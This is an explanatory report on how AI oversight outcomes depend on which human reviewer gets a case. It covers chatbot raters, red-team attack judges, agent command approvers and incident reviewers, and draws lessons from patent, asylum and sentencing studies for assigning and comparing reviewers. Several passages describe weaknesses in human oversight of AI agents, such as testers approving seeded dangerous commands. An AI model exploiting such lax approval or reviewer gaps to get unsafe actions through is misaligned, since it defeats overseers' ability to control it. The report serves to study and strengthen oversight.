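# How much AI oversight outcomes depend on which human reviewer gets the case

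## Where AI oversight rests on one person's verdict

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems produce or do and can reject it. Some of these people rate chatbot answers. Others judge whether an attack on a model's safeguards worked, approve the actions of software agents, or investigate events in which an AI system may have contributed to harm. In all of these jobs, a person gives a verdict on a case, and often nobody else looks at it, though a colleague might have decided differently.

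Wherever an institution assigns similar cases to different people, the outcome may depend on who gets the case. Researchers have studied this among court judges, patent examiners and asylum officers, because their cases are often assigned almost at random. In this report, a *reviewer* is anyone who decides such cases, from a paid rater to a judge, and a *case* is one item that needs a decision.

### Four kinds of reviewer

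Raters judge the outputs of language models, mostly to produce training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core method for shaping how chatbots behave, a case is usually a prompt with two responses, and the rater picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A single verdict therefore affects the chatbot very little, though a rater's habits can affect it more because they are repeated over thousands of cases.

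One rater per case appears to be the usual arrangement. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of learning from preference data, took a dataset in which four people had judged each of 10,461 comparisons and kept one judgment per comparison at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments per response, which many open datasets lack. In one of its source datasets, most comparisons had a single rater. Both papers draw on experience with the data, and neither surveyed practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that this work is too closed to check whether the models match the instructions the raters received.

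Even with more raters, the verdict still depends on who they are. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Red-teamers attack a model to find out whether they can get harmful output from it. A judge, human or automated, then decides from the attack and the model's response whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers use the share of successes, called the attack success rate, to compare models and defences. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 13 used human annotation, 39 used a trained classifier and 35 used a language model as judge, with many combining methods. But researchers also use human verdicts to check the automated judges, and one person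 may supply all of them. The first author alone assigned the 1,040 reference labels in Wan and colleagues' own study. The paper acknowledges that another annotator could have labelled some responses differently, partly because people know more about some subjects than others. For example, someone who can program can tell whether a code snippet would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

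Their comparison also suggests how much a result can depend on the judge. On the same 520 responses from one model, one classifier labelled 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%, while the human annotator labelled 5.0%. The lowest and highest figures both come from programs, so the range doesn't show how much human judges differ. Some teams use several people. For *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, annotators labelled 1,584 runs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

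Approvers decide on the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. They may review a single action for which the agent requests permission, or a finished piece of work, which in programming is usually a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). Their verdict determines whether the command runs or the change goes in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is also its overseer, which nearly guarantees that one person decides alone on permission requests.

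A lone reviewer may not look closely at what an AI agent does. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. But in a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Only 21% relied on another developer when reviewing agent-written code.

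For finished work there are better records. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined pull requests in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that use agents, and averaged the shares across projects:

| Humans who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
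| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent-written change, "the author" is normally the person who set the agent to work, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether that person counts as an independent reviewer. Either way, one person was the only human check on about 45% of agent-written changes, and a further third had no human check. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), however, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and AI tools alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. In the subset of projects that also had human-written pull requests for comparison, the share without review was 29%. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the pooled share of merged agent-written changes without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to roughly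 12% by February 2026.

Software now handles some approvals that people used to give. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have by default used an automated check instead of permission prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Incident reviewers take up a case after something suspicious or harmful has surfaced. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which may end with a call to the police. The description does not give the number of reviewers per case. Serious cases can involve many people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting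 Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police about a user who later became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and management decided against it.

Editors of public incident databases do a related job when they decide whether an event counts as an AI incident and how to classify it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, identifies recurring patterns of structurally ambiguous incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that manual review leaves classification open to individual reviewers' biases and abilities. Companies face the same decision where the law requires them to report serious incidents. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and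 colleagues, 2026), the EU and California have such rules, and New York's will follow in 2027. Someone has to conclude that an event meets the definition before the company reports it, but how often one person does so alone is less clear than for the other three roles.

### Two reviewers, one queue

Suppose two reviewers work through the same queue of model responses. Reviewer A flags 10% as unsafe and reviewer B flags 25%. A reviewer's *leniency* is the share of comparable cases they let through, so A's leniency is 90% and B's is 75%. *Reviewer dependence* is how much a case's outcome would change if another reviewer from the same pool had received it. Its most direct measure is the *disagreement rate*, the share of cases on which two reviewers drawn from the pool would give different verdicts.

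The two flag rates only limit how much A and B can disagree. If B flags everything that A flags, they disagree on 15% of cases. If they never flag the same case, they disagree on 35%. Even if two reviewers each flag 10% of the queue, they could disagree on up to 20% of it.

In the mildest version, B simply sets a lower threshold. Out of 100 cases, 75 pass and 10 fail whoever reviews them, and the outcome of the other 15 depends on the reviewer. Contested cases can be the ones that matter. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges on 1,040 responses. The judges agreed on 928, nearly all of them failed attacks, and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator had marked as successful.

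### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers who agree with one another can all be wrong. In *Noise* (2021), a book on human judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias from noise. Mishra (2022), in *Book Review*, describes bias as a predictable, systematic deviation. Noise is the scatter among judgments that should be the same.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. If all the commands were equally easy to spot, two testers drawn at random would both approve about 75% of the time and disagree about 24% of the time. When they disagree, the outcome depends on which tester gets the case. When both approve, they make the same error, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

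A shared standard can have the same effect even when everyone applies it correctly. In a letter to a Canadian minister about the Tumbler Ridge case, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the June 2025 review had found no credible and imminent planning, which the company then required for a police referral. OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. A different reviewer using the old criteria might well have made the same decision.

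Scoring two AI systems with the same judge can still produce a misleading comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable to attack. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's outputs, so the expected attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends, but it does not require anyone to compare overseers, measure how often they disagree or keep their standards aligned. The rule, *Article 14* in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation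 bias. The article comes closest to addressing differences between reviewers in its rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This guards against one person wrongly confirming a match. Effective oversight is also hard to verify, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives it as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

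### Level, pattern and occasion

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein further divide noise into differences of *level*, *pattern* and *occasion*, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Judges differ in level when some give harsher sentences than others for bank robbery. Insurance underwriters differ in pattern when they price a specific policy differently because each responds to the particular case in their own way. A radiologist shows a difference of occasion when they read the same mammogram differently on another day. The combined effect can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance.

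In the queue above, the gap between 10% and 25% is a level difference. If A and B had both flagged 15%, but A mostly for medical advice and B mostly for insecure code, they would differ only in pattern. If A saw a case from last month again and reversed the verdict, that would be an occasion difference.

Wu and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how people who supervise agents differ from one another. They asked developers how much autonomy they grant agents in 11 activities, including testing, documentation and security work. Differences in the overall level of autonomy developers grant explained 27.6% of the variance, and differences between the activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% combines each developer's own pattern across activities with measurement error and anything else the survey did not capture. These figures do not carry over directly to approvals, because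 autonomy is a general setting rather than a verdict on a case, and the developers reported it themselves.

The tester experiment hints that the same person's verdict may vary from one occasion to another. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Fatigue or habit is a plausible explanation, but establishing it would require giving the same person repeated cases.

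### Letting chance assign the cases

Reviewers A and B may flag cases at different rates only because they get different cases. B may work the night shift, when worse material comes in, or a supervisor may send B the difficult cases. If a coin toss decides who gets each case, A and B will get about the same mix over enough cases, and any gap too large to be chance must come from a difference between the reviewers.

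*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) introduces the *leniency design* with an example of two patent examiners, one tough and one soft, who receive applications by coin flip. Real offices rarely assign cases this way. The US patent office first sorts applications by technology into groups of specialist examiners, and only within such a group is assignment *as good as random*, meaning that it is unrelated to what the cases are like. The fair comparison is therefore between examiners in the same group at about the same time.

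Economists mostly use the method to study what a verdict causes. Many patent applications are close calls that a lenient examiner would grant and a strict one would refuse. Some startups therefore get a patent by chance while similar ones don't, and researchers can compare how the firms fare afterwards. Measuring how much outcomes depend on the reviewer requires only the gap in leniency. However, comparing average approval rates will miss cases where reviewers approve different kinds of applications but the differences cancel out.

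Random assignment is easier in some of the four AI roles than in others. Items to be rated or flagged accounts in a shared queue can easily be assigned to reviewers at random. A developer who approves her own agent's commands is not randomly assigned them, so comparing approval rates across developers also means comparing their projects, agents and instructions.

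## How much the examiner, judge or asylum officer mattered

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey counted how often trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison. Defendants were assigned to judges by chance, yet the strictest judge imprisoned 57.7% of those convicted and the most lenient 33.6%. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025) describe this study in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* and credit the economist Kling with pioneering the modern method in 2006, when he used differences between judges to estimate how the length of a prison term affects later earnings. At least 136 economics studies have since used the method, and the reviewers in Chyn and colleagues' list include radiologists, emergency call-takers and ambulance companies.

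The work on patents, asylum and sentencing shows how large the gap between reviewers can be, and how hard it is to pin down.

### Patent examiners

At the US patent office, the supervisor of each group of specialist examiners (an "art unit") assigns each application to one examiner, who normally keeps it to the end. For *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003) interviewed about 20 current and former examiners. One person told them that there may be as many patent offices as there are examiners. To test this, they took 182 patents whose validity a federal appeals court had ruled on, identified the 196 examiners involved, and collected the 298,441 patents those examiners had issued since 1976.

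The examiner's identity accounted for 3% of the variance in a patent's number of claims (the statements that define what it protects), about 8% in its approval time and nearly 12% in how often later patents cited it. These figures do not control for technology, but separate tests that did still found differences between examiners too large to be chance.

The study covers only patents that examiners granted, so it cannot show how often another examiner would have refused. Its citation results are also ambiguous. An examiner's patents may attract many citations because the examiner allows broad claims or works in a fast-moving field.

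Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012) compared examiners within the same art unit, using 9,846 applications from January 2001 that had reached a final outcome. Of these, 72% became patents. Examiners with at least five years' experience granted about 11 percentage points more of their applications than those with a year or less. When the most experienced examiners granted a patent, they were 13 points more likely to have done so without first rejecting the application. They also cited fewer earlier patents, which suggests that they searched less. These results don't establish whether the experienced examiners were too lenient or the new ones too strict.

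The comparison is fair only if experienced examiners don't get better applications. Lemley and Sampat asked roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors about this. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and a minority gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner finished first. Experienced and inexperienced examiners also received applications that were much the same in length and in the number of countries where the applicant had filed.

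A further check compared American decisions with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. Among inventions the European office had refused, American examiners with five or more years' experience were 12 to 17 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than new examiners, while among those it had granted, experience made no detectable difference. This pattern is hard to explain by experienced examiners receiving better applications, and it suggests that the examiner mattered most for weak or contested ones.

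Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, raise the most serious doubt about this research. They tested 2.7 million applications and rejected the hypothesis that applications are matched randomly to examiners within art units. Particular technologies cluster with particular examiners, even within narrow subclasses, and more specialised examiners grant less often. Part of any gap in grant rates between two examiners in the same unit may therefore be due to the technologies they handle. The problem is smaller in computing and software, and Righi and Simcoe found no evidence that supervisors steer the broadest or most important applications to specific examiners. The differences in leniency are probably real, but their size is less certain than the early studies implied.

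Some of the differences between examiners come from how much time they have rather than from temperament. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application, and found that the same examiners then granted more. Senior examiners' higher grant rates therefore partly reflect having less time per application.

The 11-point figure compares group averages, which hide differences within each group. The World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs* reports a figure for individual examiners, taken from a study of what patents are worth to startups. Moving an application from an examiner at the 25th percentile of leniency to one at the 75th raised a startup's chance of a patent by 11.8 points.

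### Asylum officers and immigration judges

People who apply for asylum in the US on their own initiative first see an asylum officer. If the officer does not grant asylum and the applicant has no other legal status, the case goes to an immigration judge, who hears it from the beginning. Judges also decide the claims of people who ask for asylum only after the government has begun to deport them. Officers and judges therefore see different pools of cases, so their grant rates are not directly comparable.

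Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed both. For officers, they had about 133,000 decisions from 1999 to 2005 by 884 people in eight regional offices, where clerks assign cases randomly. They compared officers only with colleagues in the same office, and only on applicants from countries with many successful claims. An officer counted as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. Four of the eight offices show how much the result varied:

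| Office | Average grant rate | Officers who were outliers |
|---|---|---|
| D | 62% | 2% |
| A | 35% | 6% |
| G | 38% | 35% |
| H | 26% | 51% |

In offices with low grant rates, a smaller deviation from the office average makes an officer an outlier. The threshold was 13 points in office H and 31 in office D. This does not fully explain why some offices had more outliers, because offices A and G had similar averages but very different shares of outliers.

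Grant rates still varied widely between officers when the comparison was limited to one nationality. For Chinese applicants in office H, officers' grant rates ranged from 0% to 68%, with an average of 15%, and 60% of the officers were outliers. Some of that variation is due to chance, because the analysis included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer with exactly 25 cases and a true grant rate of 15% would count as an outlier about a quarter of the time by chance. But one officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none, which chance cannot explain.

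The officers in Office C differed much more in their grant rates for particular nationalities than in their overall grant rates. Only 9% of them were outliers across all the selected countries together, so the office would have looked consistent to anyone who checked only the overall rates. For Indian applicants, however, the officers' grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%, and 15 of 39 officers were outliers.

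A supervisor reviewed every decision these officers made, but their grant rates still differed. The main reason to doubt the size of the differences is that the figures combine seven years of decisions. Grant rates fell after the attacks of September 2001, especially in two offices, so the differences between officers may partly reflect the years in which they served.

The best-known result on immigration judges from Ramji-Nogales and colleagues concerns Colombian asylum seekers in Miami. One judge granted asylum in 5% of cases involving Colombians, and another in the same building granted it in 88%. Courts assign cases to even out workloads, without regard to merit, with exceptions such as separate lists for children's cases. The two figures are the extremes for one nationality in one court, and the researchers singled them out because they are so far apart.

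The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to control for more factors. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) covers 595,795 applications that courts completed between 1995 and 2014. Its statistical model accounts for factors including the applicant's nationality, language, dependants and legal representation, and the judge's gender and experience. For an applicant with average characteristics, GAO estimated that the grant rate from 2007 to 2014 would vary across judges by 47 percentage points if the case had come from an asylum officer, and by 57 if it had started in court.

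These estimates have two weaknesses as measures of how much the judge mattered. GAO could not account for the strength of each claim, because the court system's database does not record the facts of the claim. The model also compares judges across the country, but an applicant's address determines the court, and judges in different cities may see applicants who differ in ways the database does not capture. The estimated variation between courts was 29 and 38 points. An earlier GAO report found that, even after accounting for nine factors, the San Francisco court was 12 times as likely as the Atlanta court to grant asylum to applicants who had come forward themselves.

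GAO compared judges within the same court in cases referred by asylum officers. Grant rates ranged from 23% to 83% among 33 judges in New York and from 0% to 17% among 24 judges in Miami. GAO did not adjust these ranges for nationality or anything else. It also counted withdrawn and abandoned applications as not granted, which lowers every rate. The Miami figures therefore do not show that the court became consistent after *Refugee Roulette*.

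The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC) at Syracuse University obtains the court records through freedom of information requests. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, New York judges' denial rates ranged from 3% to 58.5%, and an applicant's chance in San Francisco or Newark ranged from 3% to 90%. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* covers 223,469 decisions by 492 judges in fiscal years 2016 to 2021 and also found significant variation between judges. Like GAO, TRAC cannot see the merits of individual claims, and its *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* acknowledges that some variation is natural because cases differ.

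According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the *Stanford Law Review* asked the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky to respond to *Refugee Roulette*, and he concluded that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency.

### Criminal sentencing

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges the same 20 files, based on real defendants, and asked what sentence they would impose in each case. Because every judge saw the same files, the facts of a case could not explain differences in the sentences. In one extortion case, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. The judges may have decided differently in court, because in the study they did not meet the defendants or hear the lawyers, and the sentences were hypothetical.

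Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used real sentences from courts that assign cases to judges at random. They estimated that in 1986 and 1987, just before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in their average sentence. Because no two judges sentenced the same defendant, the method detects only differences between judges' averages and misses disagreements that cancel out over a caseload.

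### Why seventeen years and five months can both be right

The extortion case produced a gap of 17 years and the random assignment study a gap of about five months, but the two are consistent because they measure different things. The first is the gap between the two most extreme of 50 judges on one file, and the second is the expected difference between two judges' averages over many defendants. Those averages don't show how judges differ by type of offence, such as being hard on fraud and easy on drug offences.

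Studies that give many reviewers the same case measure level, pattern and occasion differences together. The World Bank piece gives a small example from a competition in which panels of five or six judges scored the same six firms. If the judges had differed only in generosity, they would all have ranked the firms in the same order, and each firm's best and worst ranks would have matched. Instead, the correlation between best and worst ranks was 0.57, and most firms that one judge ranked first were ranked near the middle by another.

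Studies that rely on chance assignment have the advantage of using real decisions that had consequences, usually in large numbers. But as with reviewers A and B, overall rates give only a minimum and maximum for how often two people would disagree. If New Jersey's strictest and most lenient judges of 1932 had sentenced the same defendants, they would have disagreed about prison for at least 24% of them, and possibly for as many as 91%.

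Even among studies of the same kind, published figures summarise the spread in different ways. Suppose that reviewers' leniency follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 10 percentage points. That one pool would produce all of these numbers:

| How a study might report the spread | Expected size |
|---|---|
| Average gap between two reviewers drawn at random | 11 points |
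| Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | 13 points |
| Gap between strictest and most lenient of 5 reviewers | 23 points |
| Gap between strictest and most lenient of 30 reviewers | 41 points |

The gap between the harshest and most lenient reviewers grows with the number of reviewers, even if the reviewers are no less consistent. In an experiment also reported in the 1932 study, over a hundred mathematics teachers marked the same exam and gave it anything from 28 to 92. Some of that range may reflect the number of teachers, since a group that large is almost certain to include a few who mark very unusually.

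On the same bell-curve assumption, the 12-point gap between patent examiners at the two percentiles implies an average gap of about 10 points between two examiners drawn at random. The 60-point range among New York's 33 immigration judges implies an average gap of about 16 points, which is less than twice the figure for examiners, although the headline figures differ fivefold. The conversion is rough, since leniency may not follow a bell curve. The New York figure probably still overstates how much the judges themselves differ, because GAO included judges with as few as 20 cases, and chance widens the range when some judges have so few.

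### What carries over to AI review

The conditions that produced these spreads are also common in AI oversight. Patent examiners and asylum officers work through long queues, and one person does most of the work on each case. The standards leave room for judgment. An asylum officer has to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth, and a patent examiner has to decide whether an invention would have been obvious to a specialist. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes a similar kind of judgment. Time pressure may also carry over. Patent examiners earn credit for finishing cases but not for extra searching, and raters or approvers with quotas have much the same incentive.

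The spreads range from 2% outliers to 51% among offices of a single agency that apply the same law, so their size is a poor basis for guessing how far a given pool of AI reviewers will differ.

The consequences of a verdict also differ from those in AI review, because courts and patent offices have appeals. An asylum seeker whom an officer turns down gets a new hearing before a judge, and can then go to an appeals board and a federal court. A patent applicant can amend the claims and contest even a "final" rejection. A strict first reviewer therefore does less lasting harm than the raw grant rates suggest. In AI review, a developer can revise and resubmit a rejected code change, but nobody appeals a rater's low score for a chatbot answer. A dangerous command that an approver lets through may run before anyone else sees it.

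Patent examiners who reject an application must write a detailed analysis of the grounds, which a supervisor or the applicant can check. A rater who picks one of two responses may record only the choice. Researchers can still compare how lenient such raters are, but they will have less evidence to explain the differences.

Long tenure matters mainly because it gives researchers enough decisions to estimate one person's leniency fairly precisely. Patent examiners typically gain the right to sign off alone after four to six years, and nearly 30% of the applications in Lemley and Sampat's sample went to someone with at least eight years in the job. Where human reviewers of AI leave within months, each has to decide many cases quickly to allow the same estimate. But a company can retrain or reassign a rater whose verdicts are far out of line, which is much harder to do with a judge.

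## Assigning cases so that reviewers can be compared

An organisation that reviews AI outputs can plan how to compare reviewers before the first case arrives. Economists studying patent examiners had to work out afterwards which examiners they could fairly compare, because supervisors had not assigned applications with research in mind. To plan the comparison, the organisation defines the pool of cases and reviewers, sorts the cases into groups, randomly assigns a reviewer to each case within a group, logs every assignment, and sets aside some cases for double review and for testing reviewers against known answers.

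### The pool and the groups

The pool consists of the cases under study and the reviewers who could have received any of them. A review team can record who was on duty, but patent researchers have to reconstruct who was available. Feng and Jaravel (2019), in *Online Appendices for Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, counted an examiner as available if they had handled at least one application in the same art unit that year.

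The comparison should exclude cases that were not randomly assigned to a reviewer. Feng and Jaravel left out follow-on applications, which almost always return to the examiner of the original. A revised code change that returns to its first reviewer should be excluded for the same reason.

Grouping cases by type matters because reviewers often see different mixes. Suppose two equally strict raters each flag 30% of medical answers and 10% of code. If 80% of the first rater's cases are code and 80% of the second's are medical answers, their overall flag rates are 14% and 26%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix and disappears when the two types are compared separately.

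Published figures can have this problem too. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people tried to complete tasks on websites, and their success rates on first attempts at the unmodified tasks ranged from 60% to 89%. They may not have worked on the same mix of websites and difficulty levels, so we can't tell how much of that spread comes from differences between the people. They were doing tasks rather than reviewing them, but the same caution applies when comparing raters' flag rates.

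The usual model is to group patent applications by art unit and year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues include the year because the set of examiners in a unit changes over time. For AI review, a group might be all medical answers that arrived in the first half of March. If one set of judges sits on weekends and another on weekdays, Chyn and colleagues advise controlling for weekend versus weekday, because cases are randomly assigned only among the judges within each set.

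The labels that define a group must be set before the reviewer opens the case. Righi and Simcoe found that 20% of granted patents changed main technology class during examination, and nearly 70% changed subclass. A label from the final record therefore partly reflects the examiner's work. Similarly, a harm category that the rater fills in would partly reflect the rater's work.

Narrow groups make comparisons fairer but leave each reviewer with fewer cases per group. A group with only one reviewer adds nothing to the comparison.

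### The random draw, the log and the cases held back

Within each group, software should draw the reviewer at random from those on duty. The patent office's informal rules can work nearly as well, provided nobody can choose a serial number or look ahead in the queue. These rules can also be detected in assignment records. If an art unit ignores serial numbers, about a tenth of each examiner's applications should end in each digit. Feng and Jaravel found many units where the last digits were spread far too unevenly for that, which means those units were assigning by last digit.

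Each case should be randomly assigned to a reviewer separately. At weekend bail hearings in Miami, one judge takes all the cases of one type on a given day, and people arrested on the same day may resemble one another. Chyn and colleagues therefore treat the whole shift as the randomly assigned unit. Similarly, if a rater receives 100 responses from one AI system in a single batch, that counts as one random assignment, not 100.

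Small batches have a related weakness. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ, warns that the people who label a given batch may not resemble the whole pool, even when the pool is representative. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which tested ways of evaluating AI answers to patients' questions, randomised which batch each question appeared in and the order of questions within each batch, so that fatigue and drift over time did not affect the same questions for everyone.

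For each case, the log should record the group label, the reviewers available, the reviewer first drawn, every skip and handover, the final verdict, and who gave it. Patent data are less complete. Righi and Simcoe could see only one examiner per application and could not tell whether someone else had passed it on.

The team should pick the cases for double review at random, within each group and before anyone has given a verdict. If supervisors send only doubtful cases to a second reviewer, the disagreement rate applies only to those cases, not to the whole pool. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict or know that there was one.

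Seeded cases, such as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, have a known correct answer and should look like any other case. They can reveal errors that reviewers share, which double review misses. Reviewers' flag rates should exclude verdicts on seeded cases, because the team chose how many of those cases deserve a flag.

### Testing whether chance did the assigning

If the draw worked, nothing known about a case beforehand should predict which reviewer in a group gets it. Analysts can test this with features such as the length of a response, the system that produced it and an automated risk score. Chyn and colleagues describe two versions of the test. The first checks whether the average of each feature differs between reviewers by more than chance would explain. The second checks whether the features together predict how lenient the assigned reviewer is. The second is better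 at finding imbalances that distort comparisons of leniency, but it can miss reviewers who get particular kinds of cases and are no stricter than their colleagues.

In the Miami data, which cover 91,282 weekend cases and 146 judges, criminal history and type of charge strongly predicted whether a defendant was released before trial. Together with the other features tested, they did not predict the judge's leniency (p = 0.21). This result is informative because these features clearly matter to the release decision; balance on features that judges ignore would prove little. Chyn and colleagues had left criminal history and type of charge out of the grouping to use them in this test.

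Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran a similar check on 32,514 first-time patent applications by startups. Seven of eight features, including venture capital funding, had no statistically significant relationship with the examiner's tendency to grant. One exception is unsurprising, since eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

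They also warn that the F-test, the standard statistical test for differences across reviewers, is unreliable when there are many reviewers. A simple alternative is to shuffle the reviewers' names within each group a thousand times and count how often the shuffled log is as uneven as the real one. Passing any such test does not prove that assignment was random because, as Righi and Simcoe point out, more data or better measures might still reveal a problem.

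### How assignment goes wrong

**Specialists get particular kinds of cases.** Righi and Simcoe tested whether patent applications in the same technology subclass, art unit and year were distributed randomly among examiners. They rejected random allocation at the 1% level in 58.6% of tests in chemistry and materials, compared with 2.2% in computer architecture and software. Chance alone would produce about 1%.

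Finer groups remove much, but not all, of this sorting. In chemistry, the number of related filings for an invention, a rough sign of its value, differed between examiners in 31.8% of tests. That share fell to 6.3% when the comparison accounted for subclass.

Specialised patent examiners grant a smaller share of applications, about 3 percentage points less for each standard deviation of specialisation, but the reason is unclear. They may find more of the earlier inventions that count against an application, or their technologies may attract weaker applications. Similarly, a doctor who flags many medical answers may be finding more errors or receiving worse answers. The team can compare doctors only with other doctors, or have generalists also review a random share of the doctors' cases.

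**Raters choose their own tasks.** If raters pick from an open list, quick ones may take the short cases and cautious ones may avoid disturbing material. Some raters will then have far more cases of a particular length or topic than others. Offering each rater one randomly drawn case at a time, and logging refusals, solves most of this problem.

**Severe incidents go to senior staff.** The severity score at intake then predicts almost perfectly whether a senior or junior reviewer gets the case. If junior staff never see a severe case, no statistical adjustment can show how the two groups differ on severe cases, because there are no junior verdicts to compare. Senior reviewers can still be compared with one another. To compare them with juniors, the organisation could give juniors a random sample of severe incidents for a second verdict that has no effect on the outcome.

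**Reviewers return difficult cases.** Suppose two equally strict reviewers draw 100 cases each, and each would flag 20. One of them hands ten of those 20 to the other. The first now flags 10 of 90 cases, or 11%, and the second flags 30 of 110, or 27%. When this happens, the log has a high rate of skips and handovers, and the final caseloads fail the test for random assignment although the original draws pass it. Counting each case under the reviewer who first drew it brings both rates back to 20%. But some verdicts counted under one reviewer are then a colleague's, so frequent handovers hide real differences between reviewers.

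**Red-teamers pick their targets.** Someone who attacks the weakest model will have a high attack success rate whoever judges the results. A sign of this problem is that only one or two people attack each target or type of harm. If attackers also judge their own attempts, a lenient judge looks the same as a skilled attacker. Assigning targets at random fixes the first problem, and having someone other than the attacker, chosen at random, judge each attempt fixes the second.

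### One reviewer, every reviewer or some overlap

What the team can learn depends on how many reviewers see each case. The table shows the workload for a pool of 20 reviewers and 2,000 cases.

| Design | Reviews | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per case | 2,000 | With random assignment, who is stricter overall and on each known type of case; only upper and lower limits on disagreement |
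| Every reviewer on every case | 40,000 | Strictness and disagreement for every pair of reviewers, even without random assignment |
| One reviewer per case, and a second on 10% | 2,200 | The same as with one reviewer per case, plus the average disagreement rate in the pool |

Even if every reviewer judges every case, an analyst can't tell whether a difference between two reviewers is lasting or comes from a passing mood, because each reviewer sees each case only once.

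Educational testing has long used designs in between. In *Judging Plans and Facets*, Linacre (1997) describes 32 students who each wrote three essays. Having 12 judges mark every essay requires 1,152 ratings. A plan with partial overlap requires 180, and a minimal plan in which one judge marks each essay requires 96. The minimal plan still puts all the judges on one scale because each student's three essays go to different judges, but the estimates are much less precise. It also relies on a statistical model that assumes each judge is equally strict with everyone.

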